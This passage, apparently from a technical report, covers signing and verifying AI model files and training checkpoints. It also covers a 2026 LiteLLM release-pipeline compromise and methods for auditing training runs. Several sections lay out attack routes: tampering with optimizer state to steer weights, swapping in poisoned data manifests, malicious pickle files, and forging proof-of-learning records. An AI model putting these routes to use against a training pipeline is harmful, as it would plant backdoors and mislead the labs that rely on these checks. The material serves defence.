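A model is usually a folder. The invented lab's finished model might have three files of weights totalling 14 GB, a configuration file that describes the network's layers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of these with one signature:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder.
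2. It writes a list of the files' paths and digests.
3. It signs the list.
4. It saves the list and signature in a separate file beside the model, along with a public key or certificate for checking them.
5. Before loading the model, the user's tool verifies the signature on the list, hashes the files again and compares the digests.

The signature check fails if a file has been changed or removed and, by default, if one has been added. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing an IBM model with about 2 billion weights and then deleting its configuration file. The next check fails even though the weights are intact.

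A signed list of file digests ties the files together and lets users check only the ones they need. This is useful because, as CoSAI notes, some websites offer the same weights in several formats. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that anyone could then combine signed files that don't belong together, such as this month's weights and last year's tokenizer. A single digest of the whole folder would prevent that, but a user would need every file to check any of them.

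The tool also splits large files into pieces so that several processors can hash them at once. In *change default shard size to 1GB*, spencerschrock (2025) reports that increasing the piece size from about 1 MB to 1 GB made hashing 5–87% faster and the list of digests 99.9% smaller. For the invented model, the list shrinks from about 14,000 digests to fewer than 20.

The tool that checks signatures can be faulty. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command report success even when verification failed. A script that relied on the command could have loaded a tampered model, so the lab should regularly test its check with a deliberately altered model.

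Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that aren't on the signed list. This is convenient for folders that collect logs, but it could also let an attacker add a Python file that the loading program runs.

### A stored key or a short-lived identity

The format works with either a stored key or a short-lived identity. With a stored key, the lab keeps one private key for months or years and publishes the matching public key. With a short-lived identity, the signing job proves its identity with a temporary token, much as the training job does to read its shards. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the job then receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and certificate, so users can still check the model after the certificate expires.

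| | Stored key | Short-lived identity |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | A copy of the private key | Control of a job or account that can request certificates |
| How long the thief can sign | Until users stop trusting the key | Until the lab cuts off the thief's access |
| What users must know | The lab's public key | The expected identity and the service that vouches for it |
| What else can fail | The device or service that holds the key | The identity provider, certificate authority or log |
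| Where misuse appears | Nowhere, unless the lab keeps its own log | In the log, if somebody watches it |

Google (2025) argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. For most labs, that is a good reason to use short-lived identities. A lab whose signing job has no internet connection can run a private copy of Sigstore's services, or store a key in a hardware device that never reveals it. The tool has supported both since version 1.1.0.

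Users have to check the signer's identity as well as the signature, because anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can get a valid Sigstore certificate. An automated job's identity is safer to sign with than an engineer's email address. On GitHub, for example, the job's identity includes the repository, workflow file and branch, so an engineer can't use it to sign a file from a laptop.

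In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the build and SolarWinds signed the result itself, so a short-lived identity would have made no difference. CoSAI wrongly cites the attack as an example of attackers using leaked keys to sign malicious files. Google is more careful, and says that its approach guarantees a trustworthy model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### How long signing takes

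Sigstore published timings for an early version of the tool, each from a single run. The largest model tested, Falcon-7B, has about as many weights as the invented model. The table shows the timings when the tool hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel.

| Model size | Sign, 48 virtual processors | Verify, 48 virtual processors | Sign, 2 virtual processors | Verify, 2 virtual processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
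| 215 MB | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 2.8 GB | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 13.8 s | 25.9 s |
| 3.3 GB | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 22.7 s | 23.3 s |
| 14 GB | 2.1 s | 1.8 s | About 2 min | About 2 min |

On the larger machine, signing the 14 GB model took 2.1 s. About half of that was fixed overhead, since signing an 8 KB file took 1.0 s. Without parallel hashing, signing the model took 12.2 s. The smaller machine had only 4 GB of memory, so its disk speed may have affected signing time more than its processors did.

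These times are short enough for the invented lab to verify its model every time a server starts. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) recommends checking before every use because insiders can alter files that have already passed a check. It cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

### Hashing on the GPU

In an ordinary check, the server's main processor hashes the checkpoint file, and the server then copies the weights to the GPU. An attacker who can alter the weights between these two steps can change the model that runs without failing the check.

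Sentry narrows this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi tested it on models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights, comparing an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU with a 64-core AMD processor.

The headline speedup of up to 269 times was for SHA-3, a hash function that the AMD processor has no special instructions for. With SHA-256, which the processor does accelerate, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the same GPU, depending on the model and the version of the method. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup reached 52 times for the largest model.

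The processor in these tests also hashed the data in each model sequentially. In Sigstore's timings, parallel hashing without a GPU made signing a 14 GB model nearly six times faster, so Sentry's advantage over a well-configured server is probably much smaller than it was in these tests.

Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to sign, which would expose the key to the training job in the hypothetical run. The lab could instead compute the digest on the GPU and send only the digest to the separate signing job. Sentry's digests also differ from ordinary file digests, so the lab would have to sign them separately.

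Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose a similar system for Intel GPUs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They claim that it cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the heading "Performance Results" has no text under it, and they don't say which machines they tested. They also claim that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require more than 1,000 GB per second. By their own figures, the connection between a server's memory and its GPU carries only 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB would take about three seconds before any hashing.

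The sample Python code doesn't close the gap either. It hashes the model file, then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The planned hardware attestation depends on Intel technology that was not yet available. The design is still a proposal, with no published evidence of its speed.

### Which checkpoints to sign

If the hypothetical run saves a checkpoint every three hours for three weeks, it produces 168 checkpoints. The lab should sign every one, since the job may have to resume from any of them.

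But this creates a new risk. If the lab's servers accept any model with a valid signature from the lab, an attacker could replace the finished model with the checkpoint from the second week, which is less capable and has had no safety training. Every digest would match, because the lab did sign that checkpoint.

The lab can prevent this by using one identity to sign checkpoints that only the training cluster accepts, and another to sign models that have passed their tests and are ready for release. It's also best to keep the checkpoint signatures in a private log, since 168 public entries would show outsiders when the run started, how often it crashed and roughly when it finished.

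### A checkpoint written by many machines

In the invented run, 32 machines each write part of the checkpoint. If every machine signed its own part, an attacker could combine 31 parts from one save with a part from an earlier one, and all 32 signatures would be valid. The lab should instead sign one list for the whole checkpoint:

1. Each machine hashes its part in memory before writing it to storage.
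2. It sends the path, digest and training step to a coordinator.
3. The coordinator waits for all 32 reports and checks that they come from the same step.
4. The signing job reads the stored parts, hashes them and compares the results with the reported digests.
5. If everything matches, it signs the list.

The comparison in step 4 catches changes made between memory and storage. If the signing job hashed only the stored files, it would sign whatever an intruder had put there. The comparison doesn't help if malicious code on a training machine changes the weights before the machine hashes them.

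A full checkpoint takes up about 98 GB, so each machine hashes roughly 3 GB, which takes three seconds at 1 GB per second. Even if training paused for hashing at each of the 168 saves, this would add less than nine minutes to the whole run. The signing job takes another 98 seconds at the same speed, but training can continue while it runs.

If the cluster crashes halfway through a save, the checkpoint's file list stays incomplete, so the signing job doesn't sign it. The restarted training job ignores the unsigned files and resumes from the previous checkpoint.

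### Why a resumed run must check more than the weights

The model's 16-bit weights make up only a seventh of a checkpoint from which training can resume.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| More precise 32-bit copy (master weights) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of each weight's gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of each squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
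| Total | 14 | 98 GB |

The gradient measures how the model's error would change if the weight increased slightly. The two running averages are the state of Adam, a common training algorithm. The checkpoint also includes a small file with the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the run's position in the data.

If the restarted job verifies only the 14 GB of 16-bit weights, an attacker can alter the master weights undetected. After the first training step, the program rounds the master weights to 16 bits and overwrites the verified weights with the result, so the attacker's model replaces the one that passed the check.

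Altering the running averages also works. At each step, Adam updates a weight w from its gradient g as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here, m and v are the running averages, η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old values fade, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With typical settings of β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and η = 0.0001, and a gradient of 0.001, the weight moves by about 0.0001 or less in normal training, because m is at most about as large as √v.

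Suppose an attacker sets m to 1 and v to 0 in the stored checkpoint. After the update, m is about 0.9 and √v is about 0.00022, so the weight moves by 0.4, or roughly 4,000 times a normal step. By choosing a different m for each weight, the attacker can plan a specific change to the model. Many training programs limit the size of gradients, but that doesn't help here because the attacker changed the averages, not the gradients.

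The job should verify the whole checkpoint, including the small file that records the position in the data. Otherwise, an attacker could change that position so that the model trains on some shards twice and skips others.

A training job resuming from a checkpoint should also check that it has the right one. An attacker who substitutes a validly signed checkpoint from two weeks earlier could waste two weeks of GPU time. The cluster's control system can prevent this by recording the digest of the newest complete checkpoint where the training job can't change it.

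### After fine-tuning or quantization

Ordinary fine-tuning and quantization change the weight files, so the old signature no longer matches. Converting the invented model from 16-bit to 4-bit weights shrinks it from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the new version sign it and carry over the verified information about the original. The new attestation should list the original model's digest among its inputs.

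The lab has to repeat its tests on the smaller model before release, because the new signature shows only who made that model, not whether it behaves like the original.

Adapters, the small add-ons that LoRA fine-tuning produces, are easier to handle. The lab can keep the original model's signature and sign the adapter separately, as long as the adapter's record includes the base model's digest. If the lab added the adapter to the original model's folder, the default check would reject the extra file.

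Sentry can also record a digest for each layer of a model. Suppose a contractor says it retrained only the last four layers of a 32-layer model. The lab can compare the digests of the first 28 layers with those from the original model, and any difference shows that the contractor changed more than it claimed.

### Names, tags and registry entries

People ask for models by name, but a name doesn't identify a particular set of files. Many registries use tags such as "production" or "latest", which can be pointed at different files as easily as the tags in the Trivy attack.

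Account names can also pass to new owners. If a small company closes its account on a model-sharing website and the site lets somebody else register the name, programs that still request "smallcompany/translator" will download whatever the new owner uploads under that name.

A registry entry should bind a name to one digest and to the evidence for it. Once the lab approves the entry, nobody can change the digest, and a new model gets a new version number.

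| What a program asks for | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A movable tag, "model-7b:production" | Whichever model the tag points to today |
| An account and model name, "lab/model-7b" | Whatever the account's current owner offers |
| A registry entry, "model-7b, release 3" | Only files that match the recorded digest |

For the invented model, the evidence would include its signature, the training attestation, the test results and the release approval. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean notes that signatures, provenance records and bills of materials can all use the same signed envelope. In a related proposal, ralphbean follows a model from its original training to Hugging Face and then to a company that uses it. Each record is attached to the model's root hash, a single digest computed from all its files, so the records stay valid even if the model moves to a registry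 that gives it a different name.

The lab has to sign the registry entry as well as the checkpoint. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the registry could make "release 3" point to release 1, which has a genuine release signature but may have a known flaw. Tags can still help people browse the registry, as long as servers fetch checkpoints by digest.

### Allow, quarantine or block

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a promotion gate that controls which models can enter the registry, before an artifact enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans packages and model files for dangerous code. An organisation can also connect tools that monitor a model's code as it runs.

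Every claim about an artifact applies to its digest, so nobody can transfer a good test report to another file with the same name. The claims can cover the training data, code and settings, and the permissions the model needs once deployed. The gate records each decision and the reasons for it.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Allow | The invented lab's model has a valid release signature, a complete attestation and a safe file format |
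| Quarantine | An outside checkpoint has no signature and uses a format that can run code when loaded |
| Block | The same checkpoint tries to contact an unknown server during a test in a sandbox |

The last two examples are based on a case that Tan and colleagues describe. The outside checkpoint stays in quarantine until a person reviews it or its supplier provides a signature and a safer format.

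Tan and colleagues propose this gate but report no results. They plan to test it on a recreation of the torchtriton attack, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They would count a step of an attack as covered if it triggered at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so their planned measurement of false alarms on clean artifacts is just as important.

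Whether labs find the gate useful may depend on how much time quarantine reviews take. If a lab imports 20 outside models a week and 16 of them lack signatures, reviewing those 16 at half an hour each takes a full working day. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving models without looking closely.

The gate also can't reliably block a backdoored model that has a valid signature and registry entry. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot fully detect backdoors, and suggest further tests for high-risk models.

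### Signed files that run code

A model file can contain a program as well as numbers. PyTorch's ordinary checkpoint files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which stores instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call almost any Python function with arguments that the file's author chose. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore copy passwords or install a program before the user runs the model.

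A signature doesn't make a pickle file safe, because it covers any malicious instructions along with the rest of the file. CoSAI therefore suggests that an organisation's policy could reject pickle files even if their signatures are valid. A program that checks a model's signature only after loading it has already run any code inside.

Safetensors is a safer format because a program can load it without executing any instructions from the file. The file begins with the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The invented lab could store its weights, master weights and optimizer state in this format, and put the step number and other settings in a plain text file.

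This protects only the files in the safer format. A model's folder may also contain Python code for an unusual layer type, and a user who lets the loading library run that code must again trust its author. Tan and colleagues propose requiring publishers to declare any such code so that the gate can inspect it.

Labs that still need pickle have two weaker defences. One is to scan the file for functions that malicious code often uses, but an attacker may use one the scanner doesn't recognise, or package the file in a way it can't read. The other is to allow only the few functions that a checkpoint legitimately needs, which is harder to evade than a list of dangerous ones.

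PyTorch's restricted loader takes this second approach. However, its maintainers disclosed in April 2025 that a crafted file could run code even in restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, but anyone who had relied on the restriction in an older version was exposed. It is best to convert an outside pickle file to safetensors on a separate machine with no credentials or network access.

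### How widely labs sign their models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. CoSAI reports that every model the company has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. That report relies on NVIDIA's own account, which covers only NVIDIA's models.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing website, has also integrated the format, but then describes an experiment with a prototype. The prototype automatically signs each model when a user uploads it, using the user's account as the identity. This takes no effort from the user, which may remove the main reason so few developers sign their models on Hugging Face.

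Signing a model at upload shows which account uploaded it, but not whether someone altered the model beforehand. An attacker who takes over the account can also produce valid signatures.

The signing software is still young. In May 2026 its PyPI page, *model-signing 1.1.1*, listed it as alpha software, although the developers had called version 1.0 stable more than a year earlier. The latest release at that point was from October 2025.

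There is little public evidence on how many users check signatures. Somebody could count the signature files on a model-sharing website, but most checks happen on users' own machines and leave no public trace. Kaggle's prototype verifies each model itself instead of relying on users, and shows a "signed" status on the model's page. This helps people choose a model, but they have to trust the website. The invented lab's servers should therefore verify downloaded files just before loading them.

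## A malicious release with valid signatures: LiteLLM, October 2026

Loading any correctly signed model is safe only if everything the official pipeline signs is safe. On 21 October 2026, the official pipeline for LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, built, signed and published malware. The company had strengthened that pipeline after attackers compromised it in March. The October attacker got in using a key that LiteLLM had meant to revoke five months earlier.

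### From a leaked key to an owner's account

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved releases into a separate repository, began signing its container images and adopted trusted publishing. Under trusted publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline that authenticates with a short-lived token, so attackers have no permanent upload token to steal.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter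 the platform.

The platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. A token for a separate account with few permissions would have been enough, but the platform held one belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. An owner can change every repository in the organisation and switch off the rules that protect it. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not for actions taken with this kind of token.

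The attacker then added code to internal repositories to steal any credentials their automated workflows could read. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, so the attacker could now act as three people.

In its first report, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* repeats this suspicion. Jensen and Wang's analysis of 23 October replaces that first report, which LiteLLM has left online with a warning that parts of it are wrong.

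### The release and its victims

The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm. The release repository's strict approval rules blocked it, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change directly. The attacker then started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

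Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malware collected credentials whenever Python started, as in one of the March releases. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes, but LiteLLM's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20, because the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

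Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces to ClickPy, a public database of PyPI downloads. As in March, the number of infected machines may be much lower. On 26 October, Martin (2026) wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Even so, according to Help Net Security, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems.

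### Which controls held

| Control | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning by users | Held | A version or digest that a user had pinned before the attack kept the new release out |
| Trusted publishing | Worked as designed but didn't help | The upload came from the pipeline that PyPI expected |
| Branch protection (rules on who may change the code) | Held, then bypassed | The rules blocked the first attempt, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token |
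| Two-person approval | Relaxed that week | Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had enough stolen tokens to do both |
| Signature | Valid | The pipeline signed the malicious files it had built |
| Build record | Accurate but apparently unused | The container image's record named the lookalike repository |
| Workflow logs | Deleted | The attacker removed them through a third account |

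Pinning probably protected most users. Help Net Security cites an estimate by Socket, another security company, of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. At that rate, PyPI would deliver about 237,000 copies in the 1 hour and 44 minutes that the malicious version was available. If 49,000 of those were of version 1.107.0, roughly four in five were of other versions. This estimate is crude because downloads vary over the day. Waiting three days before upgrading would also have protected users.

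Container image users who relied on movable tags were less safe. LiteLLM had made its release tags immutable after March, but "latest" and "main-stable" have to move with each release, and both pointed to the malicious image.

Trusted publishing closed the route that the attackers had used in March, when they uploaded files straight to PyPI. In October the attacker had to take over the pipeline instead, which took more steps and left more traces. But PyPI checks which pipeline is uploading a file, and can't detect whether someone has made that pipeline fetch its code from the wrong place.

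The deleted logs slowed the investigation. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM said in its first report that the attacker had removed the logs of both the test and production workflows. Copies of those logs in write-once storage would have survived.

### What an owner can override

Normally, one engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release urgent fixes, so the attacker didn't need the device.

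Jensen and Wang point out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have relaxed or removed it with the owner's token. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid suspicious entries in the audit logs. The stricter rule might still have helped by forcing the attacker to make another conspicuous change, but only if somebody was watching for such changes.

Two-person approval fails in two ways here. GitHub can confirm that two accounts approved a release, but not that two people did. And if one owner can change the approval rule, a thief with that owner's credentials can get around it.

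Organisations still need someone who can change the rules, for example when the only person able to approve a release is ill. They can make that power harder to steal by keeping the owner account out of daily work and never giving its tokens to automated tools. They can also alert people outside the owner's control to every rule change, and delay each change by a day. LiteLLM's maintainers might have struggled to accept that delay during a week of urgent fixes, but an emergency exception would have given the attacker a way around it.

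### From "signed" to "safe"

A valid signature only ties a file to a key or identity. To conclude that the file is safe, a user has to make four further assumptions:

1. The pipeline took its code from the right source.
2. The builder turned that code into the file without adding anything.
3. Nobody had compromised an owner or administrator who can change the pipeline.
4. The code at the right source was itself harmless.

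In the LiteLLM attack, the first and third assumptions were false. The build machines apparently followed their instructions, and the real repository was clean. In the SolarWinds attack, the source was right but the second assumption was false.

The third assumption matters most, because a compromised owner can make the first two false as well. It is also the hardest for an outside user to check.

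Build provenance helps with the first two assumptions, but only if users check more than the name of the pipeline. Trail of Bits' *Adding build provenance to Homebrew* (2023) describes a project to let users prove that packages for Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, came from Homebrew's official build system. LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have passed an equivalent test because it came from LiteLLM's official pipeline.

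LiteLLM now signs its releases with a short-lived identity. It replaced its stored signing key on 23 October and stopped using stored keys on 15 November. These changes wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the attacker was running the real pipeline.

### Checking the expected source

According to Help Net Security, the build record for LiteLLM's container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as its source. A verifier with the rule "the source must be BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the image. A program needs to check for an exact match, because a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

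There seems to be no public report of any verifier refusing the release. After the March attack, LiteLLM published instructions for checking a container image's signature against the company's public key. The instructions didn't include a check of the source, and the company was still planning full build provenance. A user who followed the instructions on 21 October would probably have seen the malicious image pass.

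The source check would have caught this attacker, but perhaps not a more careful one. If the release workflow itself wrote the repository's name into the record, an attacker who could edit the workflow could have made it write the correct name. A build platform can prevent this by producing the record where the workflow can't change it, as SLSA requires at its higher levels. Even then, the record has to list the code that the workflow fetched. A record that named only the repository containing the workflow would have looked correct, because the workflow did run in LiteLLM's own release repository.

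Another option is to compare the released files with the public source code. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, did this after the attack. A configuration file in the release's source archive had an extra line that configured the build tool to include a folder called "cook". Neither the line nor the folder appeared in any public commit. The archive left out the folder itself, so someone who read only the archive would have seen the line but not the malware.

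This comparison would have been hard to use as an automatic test. Singh found four other files that differed from the public code, but LiteLLM's legitimate releases contained the same harmless edit. The tag for 1.107.0 also pointed to a commit labelled 1.108.0, while most of the release matched a later commit. A strict comparison would have rejected legitimate releases too, and users might have learned to ignore it. LiteLLM would first have had to make its legitimate releases match their source exactly.

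### The same attack on a training run

Suppose an attacker steals a cluster administrator's token at the invented lab. The administrator has much the same power as LiteLLM's owner. The attacker edits the template for training jobs so that it loads a second data manifest, which lists 1,000 poisoned shards and has almost the same name as the approved one. The attacker then uses one engineer's stolen account to start the run and another's to approve the finished model. Every shard matches the manifest that the job loaded, and the lab signs the result.

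The training attestation would contain the digest of the wrong manifest, so a server that compares that digest with the approved one would refuse the model. This check is stricter than the one available to LiteLLM's users because the lab approves one exact manifest before the run begins. LiteLLM's users expect new code in every release, so they can specify the repository but usually not its exact contents.

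The administrator must not be able to change the approved digest. The data team could sign the digest with its own key before the run, and a separate team could manage the servers that check it. If one administrator controls the cluster, the list of approved digests and those servers, an attacker needs only one stolen token to compromise all three.

The comparison with LiteLLM is also weaker because its attacker needed only minutes to build a malicious release. A training run on the wrong manifest would take three weeks, and somebody might notice the change in that time. An attacker in a hurry would more likely redirect the signing job to a checkpoint from elsewhere. The lab can prevent this by having the signing job reject any checkpoint whose digest doesn't appear in an attestation from the isolated cluster.

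A lab also has less reason to relax its approval rules. LiteLLM wanted to publish fixes every day, but a lab that releases a large model a few times a year can usually wait for the person with the approved device.

A malicious model would probably take much longer to discover. No outside security firms watch an internal model registry, and nobody can compare a model with its training data file by file, the way Singh compared the LiteLLM release with its public source.

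## Repeating or proving a training run

An outsider who relies on an attestation trusts the administrators of the cluster that issued it. To avoid trusting them, the outsider has to repeat the work or get proof that the builder did it correctly. Repeating a software build often takes little compute, but repeating a training run takes a lot, and the substitutes that take less all leave some part of the run unchecked.

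### Why two honest runs differ

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same output, bit for bit. If SolarWinds had made its builds reproducible, a clean rebuild from the same source would have had a different digest from the backdoored update.

Training rarely works this way because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

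(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

On the first line, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100. On the second, the computer adds the small numbers first, and their sum is large enough to change the total. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and then combines their results. In some operations, the order in which it combines them depends on which unit finishes first, so it can vary between runs on the same machine. A different order can change how the sum is rounded, and these small differences grow from step to step. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that runs with the same settings and random seed still differed by up to about 0.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). In some less stable runs, the rounding could determine whether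 training stalled.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why results differ between hardware. A chip can calculate a × b + c with one rounding or two. Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as zero. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also draw different random numbers from the same seed. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on one machine. Getting the same result on different hardware is harder, and an outsider usually has different hardware from the lab.

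### What exact repetition costs

Making training deterministic on one type of machine slows it moderately. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a program that computes attention, one of the most demanding parts of a language model, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule made its deterministic backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, up to 1.28 times faster.

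In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed whole steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Determinism and record-keeping slowed training of a model with 7 billion weights by 13–50%, most on the longest texts. On matching hardware and software, they repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got identical results every time. At these rates, the invented run would take between three days and a week and a half longer. This estimate is rough because LoRA trains only a small add-on, while the invented run trains all the weights.

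In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers must be repeatable too, since they become training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. SGLang's developers, who make a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

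Getting the same bits on different hardware adds much more overhead. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn described a library of reproducible operations in 2025, and the company then used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The library adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip, even where another order would be faster. The data loader also supplies the same text in the same order regardless of how many machines take part.

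The run covered 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. In a speed test on that many GPUs, Gensyn's software was about 5 times slower than ordinary PyTorch. The real run also hashed the model's full training state at every step, which made it about 6.7 times slower. A fivefold slowdown would lengthen the invented run from three weeks to 15 weeks.

Anyone can repeat a single step of OPEN-1B on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare the result with a published digest. Repeating the whole run on one GPU of the kind Gensyn used would take about two and a half years, so the company wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. The run stopped several times, and exact repetition let Gensyn's engineers confirm after each restart that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones.

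Donaghy and colleagues claim that the run's final digest "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared. This is true only if honest people have together checked every step, because Gensyn could have altered any step that nobody repeated. Gensyn's library is also proprietary, so auditors who use it still have to trust some of Gensyn's software.

### Cheaper ways to check

Trusted hardware is one alternative to repeating the full training run, but it shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machines. The table compares three others.

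| Method | What the trainer records | What the checker computes | What cheating would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying segments | Checkpoints, settings and the data used between them | A sample of segments again | Researchers have found shortcuts if the comparison is approximate; if it is exact, a cheat has to hope that the checker picks other segments |
| Testing the fit between model and data | Checkpoints and an ordered list of the data | The model's error on listed data at different checkpoints | No proven minimum, and a few unlisted documents may cost nothing |
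| Cryptographic proof | Digests of the data, settings and starting weights, plus a proof of each step | A short calculation on the proof | The cheat would have to break the cryptography |

### Replaying segments between checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove having trained it, and for a lab to check training done on other people's machines. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and lists the examples used in each interval. The checker picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training. An interval passes if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training.

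The proof-of-learning check must tolerate small differences caused by hardware noise, and attackers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who has only the finished model. The attacker invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, then makes small changes to training examples until each segment between checkpoints passes. In most tests, this attack produced smaller errors and took less work than the methods chosen for comparison.

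*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents attacks that always pass the original proof-of-learning check. With a stricter tolerance, the check could reject honest trainers, because nobody knows precisely how much hardware noise affects their training.

A successfully forged training record also undermines claims about which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two valid records could show different examples producing the same model. A lab accused of training on a certain article could then produce a record without it, and the checker couldn't tell which record was real.

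Xia and colleagues avoid the tolerance by requiring an exact match. In their system, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a model. At every step, the provider computes a digest that covers the data, the reported error, the size of the update and the learning rate. It also saves regular checkpoints, including the optimizer state. When training ends, the provider commits to all these records with one Merkle root. The auditor chooses steps at random only after this commitment, because a provider who knew the choice beforehand could do just those steps honestly.

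A test of this method used a 100-step run of a 7-billion-weight model with three planted faults: a false error report, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to replay. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the provider had reported an update of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, about 40% as long as the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both.

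Xia and colleagues also tried checking the steps with unusual errors or update sizes first. On a smaller model, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the provider had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. When the provider had skipped updates, the affected steps didn't stand out and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers knew which steps they had altered when they chose the sample sizes, but a real auditor wouldn't.

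The auditor needs the checkpoints, the training data and the same type of GPU and software as the original run used. A client can reasonably expect this from a provider it pays. A lab that wants to convince the public would have to reveal its data and weights, or find an auditor that both the lab and the public trust.

### How many segments to replay

If a fraction f of the segments has been altered and the checker picks s segments at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

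P = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

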